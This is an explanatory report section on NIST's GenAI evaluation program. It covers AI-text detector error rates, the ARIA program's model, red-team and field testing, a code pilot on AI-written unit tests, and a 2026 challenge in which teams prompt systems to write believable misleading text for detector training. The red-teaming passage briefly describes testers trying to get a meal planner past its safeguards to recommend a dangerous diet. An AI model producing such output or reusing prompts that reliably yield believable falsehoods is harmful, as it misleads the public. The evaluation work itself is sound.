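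Treating weaker verdicts as proof also raises a detector's false positive rate. GPTZero, for example, can label a text "mixed" and give verdicts with low confidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that counting mixed labels and less confident verdicts as AI use raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. Applicants each submit several essays, so their risk of at least one false flag is even higher.

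The pilot was not designed to measure false positive rates this low. NIST's leaderboard gave the share of AI text that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 10%, which is far too high for accusing anyone. The third test set had only 180 human summaries, so one false alarm amounts to a rate of 0.6%. If b3cd9's detector did make exactly one, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 3%. The same ten people wrote all the summaries, which adds uncertainty that this range leaves out. A detector with no false alarms could still have a true rate of up to about 1.7%. NIST would need about 3,000 independent human texts with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1%.

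## How does the program relate to NIST's AI safety work, and what happened after the order was revoked?

NIST GenAI was never part of the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program (GenAI)* (2025) places it in the Technology Test and Evaluation Division of the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL). The Department of Commerce said at the launch that GenAI's results would inform the Institute, but there is no public evidence that they did. NIST published its full report on the text pilot on 25 June 2025, after the Department had reorganized the Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

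CAISI works on different problems from GenAI. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's concerns as the adoption of AI in the US economy, the international environment for American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. CAISI measures how well models code, reason and do mathematics. It also works with other agencies to assess abilities that someone could misuse in cyber, chemical or biological attacks, evaluates Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, and studies how attackers can hijack AI agents. Telling AI-made content from human work is not on the list, and NIST put GenAI under ITL in the same briefing.

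CAISI also has agreements with leading AI companies that give it privileged access to models before and after release. GenAI lacks this access and relies on the teams that sign up.

### ARIA, the sister program

GenAI's closest relative is ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which NIST launched on 28 May 2024, a month after GenAI. It also belongs to ITL. GenAI's text pilot looked only at what a system wrote, whereas ARIA looks at what happens when people use an AI application. In July 2024 NIST described three levels of testing:

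- Model testing checks whether the application can do what its developer claims.
- Red teaming has testers try to get past its safeguards and cause harmful results.
- Field testing has people use it normally, to see what good and bad effects it has.

For a meal planner, for instance, model testing might check whether it can identify which dishes contain nuts. Red teamers might try to get it to recommend a dangerous diet, and field testers would just use it to plan their meals.

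A meal planner was one of the three scenarios in ARIA's pilot, along with "TV Spoilers" and "Pathfinder". Amironesei, Godil and colleagues reported in November 2025 that five organizations had submitted seven applications. Annotators assessed the conversations, testers filled in questionnaires, and the researchers combined the answers in "measurement trees", which turn many narrow scores into a few broad ones. Seven applications are too few to say much about AI products in general, so the pilot was mainly a trial of the method. ARIA has continued, and in September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning such evaluations.

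### What changed after January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but GenAI continued almost without a break. NIST accepted the final detector submissions a week later, then held the program's workshop and published the plans for the image pilot in March. By the end of September, it had also run the first round of a code pilot and published a plan for a new text challenge. NIST had been running voluntary evaluations for decades before the order and could continue GenAI without it.

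When the order was revoked, the program lost a likely use for its results, which could have informed the labeling guidance that the order required for federal agencies. No agency is now required to act on GenAI's findings.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 named NIST in more than 25 recommended actions. On deepfakes, it recommended that NIST consider turning another ITL program, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark for forensic work. That program evaluates tools for detecting deepfakes and shares some staff with GenAI. *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* (Guan, Zhang and Horan, 2024) presented the program, and Horan also advised the GenAI team.

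According to the March 2026 briefing, NIST planned to release a first kit of data, tools and a benchmark system in September 2026, aiming to make both examiners' assessments and the benchmark "courtroom ready". NIST also describes a deepfake evaluation, apparently part of the same program, that takes realistic faces of nonexistent people and manipulates them to make detection harder. This would cover some of the altered images that GenAI's image pilot excluded. NIST cites a 45% to 50% drop in detection systems' performance between academic tests and operational use.

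NIST linked GenAI to a more general item in the Action Plan on developing the science of measuring and evaluating AI models. This makes the program part of the administration's policy but gives it no specific assignment.

The Action Plan also called on NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework. GenAI still covers the subject. In 2024, NIST named disinformation as a possible topic for later stages, and GenAI's 2026 text plan calls for "misleading" and "inaccurate" narratives. The plan uses neither "misinformation" nor "disinformation", but it is unclear whether NIST avoided those words on purpose.

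NIST's pages now use the term "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directed federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, so the change does not indicate how capable the systems in GenAI are.

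### The code pilot

The code pilot, which had no detectors, tested how well AI can write unit tests. These are short programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and check the results. Developers increasingly use AI to write software, and a bad test can let a faulty program through.

NIST (2025) prepared 50 specifications for small Python programs, 40 simple and 10 slightly longer, none with more than two methods of 30 lines each. For each one, NIST had a correct program and two faulty ones, which the teams could not see. One faulty program contained a deliberate error, and the other did not check for invalid inputs. An AI system received only the specification and had to write tests that would accept the correct program and expose both faulty ones.

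NIST's practice example is a program that adds two whole numbers and must report an error if either input is not a whole number. The table shows how three possible tests work on it.

| Program | 2 and 3 must give 5 | "abc" and 5 must give an error | "abc" and "def" must give an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | passes | passes | passes |
| Faulty: doubles the second number | fails (gives 8) | passes | passes |
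| Faulty: does not check its inputs | passes | passes | fails (gives "abcdef") |

The middle test catches nothing, because Python already raises an error when a program adds text to a number, so even the program without checks produces the required error. Adding two pieces of text reveals the missing check, because Python joins them without an error.

NIST scored how often a system's tests accepted the correct program, how often they also caught one or both faults, and how many lines of the correct program they ran. Each team had to use NIST's prompt and at least one of its own, so NIST could see how much a better prompt helped. Teams could not supply tests written by people.

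The first round ran from July to September 2025 and the second from December 2025 to March 2026. For the second round, NIST clarified specifications that had been ambiguous about the right answer for some unusual inputs. NIST's *GenAI* page for the pilot has a scoreboard but no date for the closing workshop. Even a perfect score would show little about testing large programs. NIST also adapted some of the problems from two public collections, HumanEval and MBPP, so the originals may have been in the models' training data.

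### The 2026 text challenge

The new text challenge adds a third role, the prompter. Generator teams supply a system, and prompter teams write two kinds of instructions for it on each topic. One kind should produce an accurate text, and the other a false or misleading text that the public would believe. Detectors then score how likely each text is to be AI-written and predict what share of the public would believe its main message, which NIST calls believability.

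The design fixes several weaknesses of the pilot. Teams submit their generators and detectors as software packages, and NIST runs them on its own servers with test data that the teams never see. NIST limits the number of submissions and plans to publish results under the teams' names instead of codes. It will also run its own baselines on models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, so the test will include leading models even if their developers don't take part. ITL took a similar approach in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which tests models on blind data and started in July 2026 with tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

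NIST (2025) published the first plan for the text challenge in September 2025, and NIST (2026) revised it in February. Some of the changes are substantial:

| | September 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main evaluation | one period | two phases |
| Generators | off-the-shelf or customized models | customized systems only, built on US models |
| Generator teams | need not write prompts | must also enter as prompters |
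| AUC that counts as success for a generator | 0.5 or less | close to 0.5 |
| Believability scores that count as success for a detector | ones that match what people believe | low ones for inaccurate or misleading text |

The new AUC target is an improvement because a generator no longer gets a better score when detectors rate its text as more human than human writing. NIST now calls this result "over-deception".

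The change to believability seems like a mistake. If a false story about a bank failure would convince 80% of readers, a detector that predicts 0.8 has done what NIST asked, but under the new criterion it would score better by answering 0.1. That would reward detectors for judging whether a text is true, which is a different task. NIST's *GenAI* page for the challenge still has the September criteria for both AUC and believability. NIST said it would finalize the plan after talking to the teams, so the rule may change again.

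The September criterion is also incomplete. People would rate how strongly they believe a text on a scale from 0 to 1, and NIST would compare detectors' predictions with the share who express "high degrees of belief", but it did not say what rating counts as high. If ten readers all answer 0.7, which NIST describes as leaning toward believing, the share is 100% with a cutoff of 0.6 and zero with a cutoff of 0.8.

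NIST bans foreign models and modified versions of them from the challenge, citing "security and compliance". The ban makes the test less realistic because a propagandist can use a Chinese model, but the challenge won't expose detectors to its output.

### Why NIST wants misleading text

NIST invites people to produce convincing falsehoods so that developers can use the texts to train detectors to recognize such narratives. It also wants to learn which prompting strategies and other factors lead people to believe them.

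The project has some safeguards. The generators run on NIST's servers, normally with no network connection, and each prompt carries a label for whether it should produce accurate or misleading text. NIST may also decide never to release the full test data. That would keep the false stories from spreading but also prevent outside developers from training on them, though such training was the stated purpose. NIST's Research Protections Office, which oversees studies involving people, has reviewed the project.

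The prompts are harder to contain because each prompter team knows what it wrote. A prompt that reliably produces believable falsehoods would be useful to others. The February plan lets participants publish their research and has no special rule for such prompts.

### What had opened by December 2026

The text challenge has slipped repeatedly. The last column shows the schedule on NIST's page for the challenge.

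| Milestone | September 2025 plan | February 2026 plan | Later schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration closes | 31 December 2025 | 31 March 2026 | 30 April 2026 |
| Discussion with teams | 21 January 2026 | 27 April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Dry run opens | 28 January 2026 | 25 May 2026 | September 2026 |
| Main evaluation starts | 22 April 2026 | 27 July 2026 | no date |
| Main evaluation ends | 17 June 2026 | 30 October 2026 | no date |

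NIST's schedules include no reason for the delays. Staff shortages or budget cuts could have contributed, and so could the work of running other people's software securely, but there is no direct evidence either way.

In late October 2026, NIST listed both the text challenge and a new image watermark challenge as "Ongoing", with launches that month. The listing overstated their progress, since the same page said that submissions for the text dry run and the plan for the watermark challenge would be available "soon". Registration for the text challenge had opened and closed in the spring, but there is no sign that scored testing in either challenge had begun by December.

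The watermark challenge will test both embedding a watermark in an image and detecting it afterwards. Watermarking was one of the original order's main concerns, and unlike the pilots, the challenge deals with marks that someone adds on purpose. The usefulness of the results will depend largely on whether NIST crops, compresses or otherwise alters the images before detection, because a watermark that survives only in an unaltered file would be of little use on social media and no use against someone trying to remove it.

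The image challenge and an audio challenge for generators and detectors were still listed as "Upcoming". NIST had proposed tests of synthetic speech and of deepfakes that combine video and voice as early as July 2024.
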